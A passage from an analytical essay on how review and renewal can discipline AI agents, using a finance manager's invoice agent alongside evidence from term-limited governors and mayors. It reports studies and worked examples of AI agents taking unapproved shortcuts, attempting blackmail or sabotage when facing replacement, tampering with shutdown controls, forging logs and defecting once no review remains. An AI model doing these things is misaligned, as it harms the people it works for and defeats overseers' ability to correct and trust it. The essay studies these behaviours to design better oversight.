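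Su reads the threshold as a reason to give AI agents lasting accounts, memories and records, and describes δ as a property of the runtime rather than of the model. A runtime can make an agent's later budget depend on its present conduct, but that does not mean the agent gives the later budget any weight. Su claims only that an agent with such a record will behave as if it discounts the future, which an experiment could measure.

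Su's simulation does not measure whether an AI agent responds to the prospect of review, because Su wrote the simulated agent's response to bonuses and tenure into the program. Over 3,000 tasks, the full set of incentives raises the value produced per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67, but removing tenure lowers the latter figure by only 0.1 percent. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough to make the threshold zero, and says the most important next experiment is a test with weaker incentives. The simulation also finds that effort fades under a fixed prompt, with a half-life of 41.5 tasks. This is not evidence about AI agents either, because Su set a decay constant for that condition that implies a half-life of 41.6 tasks.

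### What happened when Su tried incentives on real models

In a separate experiment, Su tested language models on 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant might do, in four groups of 15: finding a common slot in several calendars, summarizing tables, answering questions from documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. Su ran each task under four conditions, for 240 runs in all, and a program checked every answer.

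Half of the runs included a message about competition and bonuses that said "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The smaller of two models answered correctly 90 percent of the time without the message and 86.7 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62).

The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. The small model solved every task in three of the four groups, which left only the 15 scheduling tasks on which a message could have helped. No employment was actually at stake, and the model may have treated the message as irrelevant. Most importantly, the tasks gave the model no reason to shirk. In the discipline condition, c was close to zero, so the model had as much reason to answer correctly without the message as with it. The result is good evidence against motivational slogans, but weak evidence about how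 an agent that gains from cutting corners would respond to a real, announced review.

The other comparison changed resources. In half of the runs, a runtime allocation policy sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a budget of 3,000 thinking tokens instead of 1,200. It also checked every answer and allowed one retry with feedback after a failure. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 percent. Across all tasks, it rose from 90 to 100 percent with the neutral prompt (p = 0.032). Each task cost 4.8 times as much, assuming the larger model costs four times as much per token.

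This large improvement did not come from discipline. A company that replaces a junior clerk with an experienced one, gives her more time and returns her mistakes for correction will get better work even if neither clerk cares about keeping the job. In Su's experiment, too, a different model did much of the work. The extra resources depended on the value of the task, not on the agent's past actions, so they do not meet Su's own requirement of contingency. An allocation that an agent had to earn could discipline it if the agent gave weight to earning it, but the experiment did not include one.

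### Evidence that models respond to payoffs

A better test of anticipation would give a model something to gain from bad conduct and then vary the consequences. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer to this with a text game for two agents. Each agent has to choose among options in its own case, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it has to pay for a query to do so. Querying helps the team, but the agent that queries also gives up a reward it could have earned by answering a question of its own.

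In the main test of incentives, Malenfant scripted the other agent so that the team always succeeded with a query and always failed without one. The reward for the agent's own question was 0.35. Success was worth 1 to the team, and the agent received a share of it. The agent therefore earned at least as much by helping if its share was at least 0.35 plus the price of the query. At a price of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should start to help when its share reaches 0.45.

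Malenfant varied the share and used nine prices, with 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted point, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol always queried when its share was just above the point of indifference and never when it was just below.

Other behavior did not fit a self-interested agent. Fable 5 queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions in which querying lowered its own payoff, and Opus did so in 46.3 percent. Both understood the payoffs, since they had answered every question about them correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. In this game, Fable resembles the conscientious AI agents in the invoice example.

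The game shows that some models can compare the private consequences of two actions and act on the comparison very precisely, which is part of what discipline requires. But the payoffs were explicit and arrived within the same short game, whereas the consequences of a review on day 90 are distant and uncertain. A company could reduce this difference by stating the terms of renewal as precisely as Malenfant stated the payoffs, and by making renewal part of the agent's assigned objective. The company would then have created V itself, with the risks discussed below.

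*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used seven less artificial tasks, in which an AI agent operates a computer through typed commands. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can either scale down services and ask for an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and ten models each attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

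The agents took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. Shortcuts were more common in some versions than in others.

| Change to the task | Change in the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
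| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential framing to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

Agents took shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were more useful, but dramatic language did not affect how often they took them. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm from the transcripts, the agent had tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when it stalled.

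This is evidence about c in the discipline condition. An AI agent does not get tired or bored, and it often loses nothing by following the rules. But when the rules prevent it from finishing its task, it can follow them only by leaving the task unfinished. A finance manager should therefore expect skipped checks mainly when a delivery record is missing and an invoice is due, rather than evenly over the quarter. She could reduce c directly by letting the agent report a blocked invoice as an acceptable result. In a small follow-up, giving the two Gemini models an approved way to report the obstacle reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

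The experiment provides less evidence about V. None of the versions made an agent's renewal depend on its record, and agents could respond strongly to the needs of the present task while ignoring the next term. The lack of an effect from existential framing doesn't prove that V is zero, because the comparison group took so few shortcuts that there was little for the framing to change.

### Training on the results of reviews

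Training can change an agent's behavior even if the agent has no concern for the future, and some researchers still regard it as an incentive. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the economic theory of agency to companies that adopt language models. In training on human preferences, people rank a model's answers, and a procedure then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The paper treats this as the same strategy as paying a project manager a bonus for satisfied users.

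The comparison describes the result of training better than the process. The project manager knows about the bonus while she works and can decide it isn't worth the effort. The model produces an answer, and training changes the model afterwards. A closer political parallel would be a party that studies which of its candidates won and teaches their habits to the next ones. The habits spread even if no winner adopted them in order to win. Arbel and colleagues also distinguish the responses that training builds into a model from its responses to outside incentives it learns about later.

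Training reinforces whatever passes the review, including conduct that the reviewer would reject if she understood it. If the finance manager sees only the log, an agent that opens each delivery record gets the same score as one that merely writes "opened". Because merely writing "opened" takes fewer steps, repeated training on such scores could make it the normal habit without any agent intending to deceive her.

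In one example, Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions based on its results, and scored the model by its payoff in his game. The model's weights stayed the same, but the principle is the same as in training on outcomes. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, while its use of queries fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent. In the games used for the optimization, the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so the model no longer needed to ask.

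When Malenfant removed the link between attractiveness and danger, success fell to 12.5 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for the same model with its original instructions. When he reversed the link, success fell to zero, compared with 100 percent with the original instructions. A reviewer who looked only at success in the original games would have concluded that the optimization had worked perfectly.

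Malenfant addressed this by scoring instructions on sets of games that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can succeed in all of them. He also credited a query only if it improved the result by more than the penalty for making it. Instructions produced this way led models to keep using queries when the pattern changed, although the smaller models still had trouble using the information they received. A company that trains on its reviews could similarly insert invoices that look alike and differ only in their delivery records.

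### The dilemma of valuing renewal

If an AI agent does care about renewal, because of its goals, its instructions or its training, the finance manager can use review to discipline it, which she could not do if it were indifferent. But the agent then also has a motive to secure renewal by any method that works, which may include deceiving her. Kolt sees the same difficulty in trying to give AI agents the self-interest they seem to lack, since this could make their aims harder to reconcile with their users'. Su also acknowledges that an arrangement that makes continued operation valuable to an agent makes termination a loss to it, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position.

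Experiments have shown that the danger is real, but not how common it is in ordinary work. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations of conflicting goals in which models sometimes attempted blackmail. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers told models in fictional companies that they would be replaced, and some of the models responded with extortion or leaks. They also note that shutdown experiments had reported high rates of sabotage, but a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Studies in more realistic settings found low rates. In *Instrumental Choices* itself, some agents tampered with controls that were about to shut down their computer, but the transcripts suggest that they did so to finish their assigned task.

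The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because honest work can also win renewal and may serve the agent better than deceit. In the invoice example, careful work passes with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.3. Suppose careful work reduces the agent's payoff by 5. Suppose also that the agent can skip the checks and forge the log, which reduces its payoff by 1 and passes with probability 0.8. The agent's best choice then depends on δV, the weighted value of renewal.

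| Value of renewal, δV | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Careless work with an accurate log |
| 2 to 40 | Careless work with a forged log |
| Above 40 | Careful work |

Over a wide range of renewal values, the prospect of renewal leads the agent to hide careless work in its log without making it work more carefully. This leaves the manager worse off than when the carelessness was open. If renewal is valuable enough, the agent prefers honest work to hidden carelessness because honest work is slightly more likely to pass the review. But an agent that values renewal this much might also consider disabling the control that could end its access. If doing so guaranteed its position and lowered its payoff by 8, the agent would prefer it to careful work whenever δV exceeded 30, and careful work would not be its best choice at any value of renewal.

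Better detection changes the agent's behavior more than any adjustment to V. Suppose the manager compares the log with the delivery system's own records, and a forged log now passes with probability 0.4. Forging is then never the best choice. The agent is openly careless if δV is below about 8.3 and careful if it is above. The agent must also be unable to reach the control that ends its access, or it might still prefer sabotage when δV is high. The figures are invented, but they show that the dilemma is strong because the reviewer is easier to fool than to satisfy.

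One reply to the dilemma is to make replacement a smaller loss for the agent. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models might act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this helps only if an agent's goals are tied to its weights. An agent whose goal is tied to a single conversation or task would still lose everything that mattered to it when the task ended.

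Even where the policy works, reducing V weakens the agent's incentive to work carefully as well as its incentive to forge its log. In the first version of the example, lowering δV from 9 to 1 stops the agent from forging its log but does not make it careful. The manager gets poor work and a truthful record of it. She may well be better off, since she can use the record to choose a better agent, but she gives up using review to discipline the current one.

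Su would instead limit the damage. Agents begin with little authority, the runtime bases no bonus on an agent's own report, and audits come at random. The principal can also reset an agent's record easily, without negotiating with it. Easy resets make a threat of dismissal more believable, but frequent resets make Su's persistence threshold harder to meet, because an agent that expects a reset whatever it does has little reason to protect its record.

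It may be easier to reduce c than to get V right. If training has made an AI agent open delivery records routinely, and its instructions let it report a missing record instead of paying the invoice anyway, good conduct is little or no burden to it and does not depend on the prospect of renewal. The manager then needs the review to find out whether the training worked, and an agent that is indifferent to her decision has no reason to hide the result.

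## Conduct when no further review is expected

An agent in its last term cannot be renewed, so δV(qH − qL) is zero however accurate the final inspection is. An opportunist therefore works carefully only if careful work is no burden to it. Selection can still help, because an agent that reaches its last term has passed earlier reviews and is usually more likely to be a good type than a newcomer.

Suppose the company will close its invoice system after four 90-day terms, and the AI agent knows this. An opportunist is careless from day 271, when the fourth term begins. Whether it is careless before that depends on what the finance manager does at the earlier reviews.

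### How carelessness can spread back from the last term

Backward induction is a way of predicting conduct by starting with the final period and working toward the first. Suppose that every AI agent on the market is an opportunist. Any of them would be careless in the fourth and final term, so on day 270 the finance manager gains nothing by replacing the one she has, and because switching is a nuisance, she keeps it whatever its record. The agent's conduct in the third term therefore has no effect on its renewal, and it is careless in that term too. On day 180 she again expects carelessness from any agent, and again keeps the one she has. The same reasoning applies back to the first term, so her three reviews give the agent no reason to be careful.

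She can prevent this by committing in advance. If the bank connection closes automatically after a failed review, the AI agent has a reason to pass the day-270 review, because a fourth term is valuable to it even though nobody will review that term. Suppose each term in use is worth 6 to the agent before it subtracts the effort of careful work. As before, δ is 0.9, careful work passes with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.3. Careful work in the third term then raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.6 × 6, or 3.24. A pass is worth more in earlier terms because it can lead to several further terms.

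| Effort that careful work takes | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careless |
| 4 | Careful | Careful | Careless | Careless |
| 5 | Careless | Careless | Careless | Careless |

With an effort of 4, the agent would work carefully in every term if the system had no closing date. Because the date is known, the company loses careful work in two terms, one of which comes before the last review.

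The problem changes if the job continues and only the AI agent retires, because a replacement would have all its reviews ahead of it while the old agent would be entering its last term. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) models when voters will still grant a last term. In the model, a competent official who makes an effort succeeds unless circumstances turn against her. Without effort she succeeds with probability γ, and an incompetent official never succeeds. Voters look one term ahead. Unless γ exceeds the share of candidates who are competent, they always choose an untried official who will make a full effort over a proven one who will make little. In that case, first-term officials cannot earn a second term and have no reason to try.

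### Conscientious types and uncertain endings

Rewarding a good record can be worthwhile even at the last review if some agents are conscientious. Suppose half of the AI agents are conscientious, each agent retires after two terms, and the manager considers only the next term. If no opportunists imitate the conscientious agents, an agent that passes its first review will be careful in its last term with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a new agent. The manager therefore renews agents that pass, which gives opportunists a reason to imitate conscientious ones.

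If all opportunists mimicked conscientious agents, an agent that passed review would be careful in its last term with probability 0.5, while a new agent would certainly be careful. The overseer would replace every agent, so opportunists would gain nothing by mimicking. Keeping an agent that passed and replacing it are equally good for her when about three in ten opportunists mimic. The presence of conscientious agents therefore leads some opportunists, but not all, to be careful before the last term.

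Compared with a fixed closing date, an uncertain one can make an AI agent more or less careful, depending on how much effort careful work takes. If the invoice system might close after any term, the agent's record always has some chance of mattering later, but the next term also counts for less. Suppose the system closes after each term with probability 0.25, and so lasts four terms on average. The weight on the next term then falls from 0.9 to 0.675. Under the automatic rule, an agent for which careful work takes an effort of 3 is now careful in every term, including the last. If careful work takes an effort of 4, the agent is careless in every term, whereas with a fixed closing date it would have been careful in two.

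### What term limits can reveal

Term limits create last terms on known dates. Researchers can compare officials who may run again with those who may not, but the difference between them does not measure discipline alone. In the breakdown by Aruoba and colleagues, the baseline cancels out and the difference equals discipline minus pure selection plus mimicking.

In the invoice example, when three in ten opportunists mimic careful agents, about 65 percent of agents are careful in the first term, and about 65 percent of those that pass the review are careful in the second. A researcher who compared the two terms would find no difference and might conclude that reviews do nothing, although without them only 50 percent of agents would be careful in either term.

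In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) compared US governors who could run again with those barred by term limits, using data from 1950 to 1986. Under Democratic governors, taxes and spending changed when a term limit prevented the governor from running again. An earlier version of the article also found effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. The resulting fiscal cycle lowered state income in the years when the limit applied. Besley and Case took this as evidence that governors who can run again restrain themselves to protect their reputations. However, when they extended the data to the mid-1990s in a 2003 article, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared. They suspected that some omitted variable was responsible.

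Alt and colleagues proposed that the missing variable was selection. More than half of the term-limited governors in the original sample could serve only one term, so they had never had to win re-election. Over about half a century that overlapped with the sample period, nearly a third of the states moved from one-term to two-term limits, leaving only Virginia with a one-term limit. By the end, the typical governor in a last term had won re-election, and the gain from selection could offset the loss of discipline.

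The change in the laws also let Alt and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. To measure discipline, they compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. Both groups had won the same number of elections but faced different incentives. To measure selection, they compared governors in a second and last term with governors whose first term was also their last. Neither group could run again, but only the second-term governors had been re-elected.

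Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and state borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who could not. Re-elected governors differed from first-term governors in the same ways and by a similar amount. This second comparison is meant to measure how well voters select governors, but it also includes the effect of what governors learn on the job. The design also relies on one-term and two-term states having similar candidates, and a shorter limit may attract different people. Lower taxes and spending count as better performance only for voters who want them.

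Evidence on other offices suggests that a last term affects some kinds of conduct more than others. In studies of the US Congress that Alt and colleagues review, retiring members voted less often, but researchers disagreed about whether they also voted differently. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000. A last term can therefore affect policies that few people follow closely, not just taxes and budgets.

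In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2009) measured misconduct more directly. They used the Brazilian federal government's audits of how municipalities used federal money to calculate how much mayors misappropriated. Mayors who could run again took 27 percent less than mayors who could not. To reduce the influence of selection, they also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, since voters re-elected both groups. Aruoba and colleagues point out that these winners had probably made more effort than first-term officials in general, so the comparison may overstate how much the prospect of re-election disciplines first-term mayors as a whole.

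The difference between the two groups of mayors was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which makes sense if mayors in their last term still fear prosecution. It was also larger where people had less access to information. This is harder to explain, because elections should discipline mayors more when voters know what they have done. Perhaps publicity restrains even mayors who cannot run again, so the prospect of re-election makes less difference.

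### How large discipline and selection are

Aruoba and colleagues estimated discipline, selection and mimicking together for governors limited to two terms, using data on 93 governors from 32 states, nearly all in office between 1978 and 2014. They first compared first and second terms directly and found almost no difference. They then fitted a model in which good governors always make a high effort, while bad governors do so only if the better chance of re-election is worth the effort.

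They estimate that 52 percent of governors are good types. High effort raises the chance of re-election from 45 to 72 percent, a gain of 27 percentage points. The model assumes that the burden of effort varies evenly among bad governors, from nothing to the full value of a term in office. As a result, 27 percent of bad governors make a high effort to gain re-election, and the other 73 percent make a low effort from the start.

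| Effect | Change in share of governors making a high effort, in percentage points | Change in approval rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, first term | +12.9 | +2.7 |
| Selection after mimicking, second term | +7.8 | +1.6 |
| Mimicking, second term | −3.4 | −0.7 |

Without mimicking, selection would have added about 11 percentage points, which is not significantly different from the effect of discipline. The simple comparison showed so little because it measures only the difference between discipline and selection after mimicking, which is about one approval point in the model.

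Letting governors run for a second term raises voters' long-run welfare by 4.2 percent compared with a one-term limit. Aruoba and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this gain to discipline, although their own figures (8.8 of a total gain of 15.0) are closer to three fifths. Even with this gain, voters are about 12 percent worse off than if every governor always made a high effort.

The link between effort and re-election is weak partly because many elections depend on things other than performance. If voters could see effort perfectly, 42 percent of bad governors would make a high effort, up from 27 percent. If elections also depended only on performance, all of them would. A finance manager who decides on the evidence alone could in principle encourage effort better than an electorate does, if the AI agent values renewal.

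Aruoba and colleagues base these estimates on approval ratings, measured as the share of survey respondents with an opinion who call the governor excellent or good. For the first term, they stop counting ratings in June of the election year to exclude campaign effects. Ratings fall by about three points for each additional percentage point of unemployment and rise with income growth, so they reflect at least some of what governors are supposed to achieve.

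The model assumes that ratings measure voters' welfare and that effort affects ratings in the same way in both terms. If voters tire of a governor after six years, the model attributes part of the resulting drop in ratings to lower effort. If governors win approval by pandering, the estimates still show that elections affect behavior, but the welfare figures mean little. One encouraging check is that the model predicts an average rating of 54.0 for governors with a one-term limit, close to the average of 55.3 in a small sample of 30 such governors.

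Other estimates differ because researchers make different assumptions. Aruoba and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Sieg and Yoon, which assumes that governors differ in competence and ideology but not in willingness to work. Under those assumptions, a two-term limit generally leaves voters worse off than unlimited re-election, by up to 6 percent, unless long tenure is itself harmful. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can leave voters better off than no limit. A politician with less to gain from re-election acts more on her own preferences, so voters can more easily identify and remove politicians whose preferences differ from theirs.

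Smart and Sturm's argument gives the finance manager a reason to limit how much longer an AI agent can stay in use, while she still has a decision to make about keeping it. The estimates for governors are a reason for caution. When Aruoba and colleagues removed discipline from their model, elections became better at identifying good governors, but voters' welfare was still 2.3 percent lower.

### Language models in games with a known last round

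Researchers have put language models in a similar position with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 points and the other receives none. Defecting always earns more within a round, so players can sustain cooperation only if their choices in one round affect later rounds. Backward induction predicts defection in the last round and therefore in every earlier round.

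*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a shared fund. In most games, the prompt told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same player and showed it all the earlier choices. Neutral letters stood for the options, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the choice.

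| Model | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally cooperative in round 9, but then one kept cooperating and the other stopped completely. A reviewer who had examined only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect this.

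Opus 4.6's average cooperation rate of 57 percent depends heavily on which programs it played, so it does not mean that the model was undecided. Affonso tested it, like the other frontier models, only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which defected often or always. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated, and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. Its cooperation did not fall from round 9 to round 10, when retaliation became impossible, which is better evidence of how it behaves when no further review is expected.

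Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is what a player interested only in points should choose against some of these programs. One of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous choice. Cooperating with it for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, as does starting to defect in round 9, and defecting from the beginning earns 14. The player gains nothing by defecting before the last round because tit-for-tat does not anticipate the final defection. A finance manager with an automatic renewal rule is in a similar position to tit-for-tat. An agent that reasons this way will work carefully for her only until the last review.

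GPT-5 Nano's choices match what backward induction predicts, but so would those of a model that always defected. GPT-5 Nano defected almost as often after cooperation as after defection, so the length of the game may not have affected its choices.

Affonso suggests that the frontier Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasons mention fairness even in the last round. He adds that they may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The difference could affect conduct in other settings. An AI agent that values honest work might keep checking invoices after its last review, while one that had never considered the consequences of having no further review might change its conduct when someone pointed them out.

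The figures for frontier models come from one game per combination of game and opponent, for a total of 72 cooperation games for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. That is enough to establish a fall from 54 percent to zero, but not to rank models with similar results. Affonso's results may not apply to newer models, including the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol that Malenfant tested, because neighboring versions can behave quite differently. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 58.9 percent of last rounds, compared with 32.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

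### Smaller models and games of unknown length

Smaller models may not react to a last round even when a researcher points it out. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who cared only about their own tokens would contribute nothing.

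People's contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose on average at every size. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was in the final round, it still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings he tried. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. The model seems to have associated open-ended games with cooperation without working out what a particular round implied. These models are less capable than the ones most companies would now use for unsupervised work, and Teo expects backward induction to appear in larger models.

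In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without telling them when the game would end. The prompt gave the current round number, and the models could make promises in messages. Cooperation averaged between 89 and 95 percent and did not collapse at the end.

An earlier release compared this result with the prediction for players who know the final round. The comparison was later corrected, because players who do not know the game's length cannot reason backward from the last round. The result does not show that hiding the length caused the cooperation, since the same models did not play games of known length, and some might have cooperated to the end even if they had.

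Telling a model the chance that an interaction will end is an intermediate case between revealing the end date and hiding it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models that each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last. Against an opponent that never forgives a defection, cooperating does at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Cooperation should therefore be sustainable when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent.

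In their written reasons, the models often weighed the chance that the game would end. In one case, Gemini treated a 25 percent chance as a reason to maximize its points in the short term. That chance alone is too low to rule out cooperation, although Gemini's opponent had also defected in two of the three earlier rounds. An AI agent that knows an end is possible may give that possibility too much weight.

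In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied Gemini models acting as rival companies and as bidders for a shared resource. The models often cooperated when the prompt explained that everyone could gain. From the models' written reasoning, the researchers derived a formula in which the weight on other players' payoffs shrinks with the share of rounds remaining, a factor of 0.3 when three of ten rounds are left. If the formula is right, conduct could decline gradually over a whole assignment instead of collapsing at the end. But the researchers fitted it to behavior that their prompts had encouraged. When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, the models swung unpredictably between short-sighted and long-term play, unlike the steady cooperation that Pechon-Elkins and Chun observed.

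These experiments show that some language models recognize a last round and change their behavior sharply because of it. They are weaker evidence about AI agents at work, because the games last a few minutes, state every payoff, and resemble textbook examples that were probably in the models' training data. The other player in a game punishes defection by defecting, whereas a reviewer ends the agent's authority. An AI agent in its last term may also process thousands of invoices in separate sessions, and those sessions may contain no reminder that day 270 has passed.

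### An AI agent with a retirement date

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the model behind the invoice agent on day 360 and that another model will take over. The manager renews the agent for the last time on day 270. If the agent never cared about renewal, it should behave the same in its last term as in earlier ones. But an agent that behaved well in order to be renewed loses that incentive after day 270. The more its good conduct depended on anticipating the next review, the greater the risk in the last term.

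She can test this more cleanly than anyone can with governors. She might run twenty copies of the AI agent, tell ten that they face another review and ten that they will retire, and then treat each group as she said she would. Because the copies have the same type, selection and mimicking can't explain any difference in how often the two groups open delivery records, so the difference is the effect of discipline. The test could still fail if the copies recognize it as a test.

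Keeping the retirement date secret would help if the AI agent then behaved as though more reviews were coming. But the agent might find out from a public announcement by the vendor, or from an email about the new system that it reads while looking for an invoice. Secrecy also works less well as a general practice, because an agent that knows companies hide retirement dates should treat any term as possibly its last. It would then give the future less weight in every term, as in the example with a 25 percent chance of closure.

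The manager could instead arrange consequences that arrive after the last term. Officials often face these, since a governor may want another job and a corrupt mayor may go to prison. In a 2018 study of Brazil's random audits, Avis, Ferraz and Finan attributed 94 percent of the resulting fall in corruption to the threat of legal punishment or damage to reputation outside elections, according to Aruoba and colleagues. A retired AI agent has no later career and cannot go to prison, so later consequences can influence it only if it has a goal that lasts beyond its own use, such as keeping the company's suppliers paid.

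An organization that outlasts the agent may be easier to influence. For officials who cannot run again, that organization is their political party, which voters can still punish. Besley and Case found signs that Democrats lost votes in this way. But a party must also be able to control its own politicians. Klašnja and Titiunik, in *The Incumbency Curse*, studied Brazilian mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012 and found that a party that won a mayor's office suffered large losses at later elections. They attribute this to term limits combined with politicians' weak ties to their parties.

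In the invoice example, the vendor could play the party's role. The company could withhold part of the vendor's fee until an audit on day 450. This would give the vendor a reason to test how its model behaves near retirement, but it would discipline the agent only if the vendor could change that behavior.

The manager can narrow the agent's authority for the last term without knowing what the agent wants. On day 271, the manager could cut the payment limit from $10,000 to $2,000 and send larger invoices to a clerk. This would reduce the damage from careless or dishonest work but require extra labor for three months. However, if the agent values its authority and expects the cut, the last renewal is worth less to it.

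Suppose the cut under the automatic rule lowers the value of the fourth term from 6 to 5. Careful work in the third term then gains the agent only 0.9 × 0.6 × 5, or 2.7, so an agent that needs an effort of 3 to work carefully becomes careless a term earlier. The manager would have to start the extra checks on day 181 or accept less careful work in the third term to make the fourth safer.

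## What a reviewer can learn from the record

The condition for discipline, c ≤ δV(qH − qL), also depends on how much good conduct raises the chance of renewal. In the invoice example so far, careful work has passed the review with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.3. Those probabilities depend on how well the finance manager does three things that voters have trouble with: reading enough of the record, separating the AI agent's conduct from other people's mistakes, and basing her decision on what she finds.

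### Noise, luck and thin samples

Suppose the AI agent pays 3,000 invoices in a term, and the manager compares a random sample of its log entries with the delivery system's records. When the agent works carefully, 1 percent of invoices still look as if it skipped the check, because a supplier used a wrong order number or the delivery system failed to register that the agent had opened the record. The figure rises to 10 percent when the agent works carelessly. The last column of the table shows the most effort the review can induce when δV is 9, as before.

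| Invoices checked | Faults allowed | Careful work passes | Careless work passes | Limit on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 8.8 |

A sample of ten invoices gives roughly the probabilities used so far. If the manager is busy and checks only five, an opportunist that needs an effort of 4 to work carefully becomes careless, even though it values renewal as much as before. Beyond 50 invoices, extra checking adds little.

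A larger sample averages out mistakes that affect one invoice at a time, but not a problem that affects the whole term. Suppose breakdowns in the delivery system keep the agent from opening 20 percent of the records, and the manager cannot tell an unavailable record from an ignored one. With ten invoices and no faults allowed, careful work now passes with probability 0.10 and careless work with probability 0.04, so the limit on effort falls to about 0.5. Checking 100 invoices would be no better, because both kinds of work would almost always exceed four faults. A list of the outages would help the manager more than a larger sample.

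### Why sampling misses rare acts

Random samples are much better at catching habits than single acts. Suppose an otherwise careful AI agent sends one payment to an account it has good reason to think is fraudulent. A manager who checks 100 of the 3,000 invoices has a 97 percent chance of missing that payment. If there are five such payments, she has an 84 percent chance of missing them all. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad payment if there is only one, she would have to check 2,850 invoices. A clean sample also does not prove much about the rest of the log. Even if 90 of the 3,000 payments were bad, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time.

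One bad payment lowers the agent's chance of renewal by only about three percentage points, so the prospect of review deters it only if the gain is no more than 0.3. Review can therefore persuade an opportunist to open delivery records all term but do almost nothing to deter it from a single theft.

The manager can do better by choosing what she checks, such as payments just under $10,000, new suppliers, and suppliers whose bank details have changed. If a program searches the whole log and finds nine in ten bad payments, the limit rises from 0.3 to about 8.

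### How voters weigh the parts of a term

American voters judge presidents largely by the economy in the election year. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, compares this to tossing a coin, because the economy rises or falls in a given year mostly by chance. He suggests that John McCain might have become president if the 2008 financial crisis had arrived a year later.

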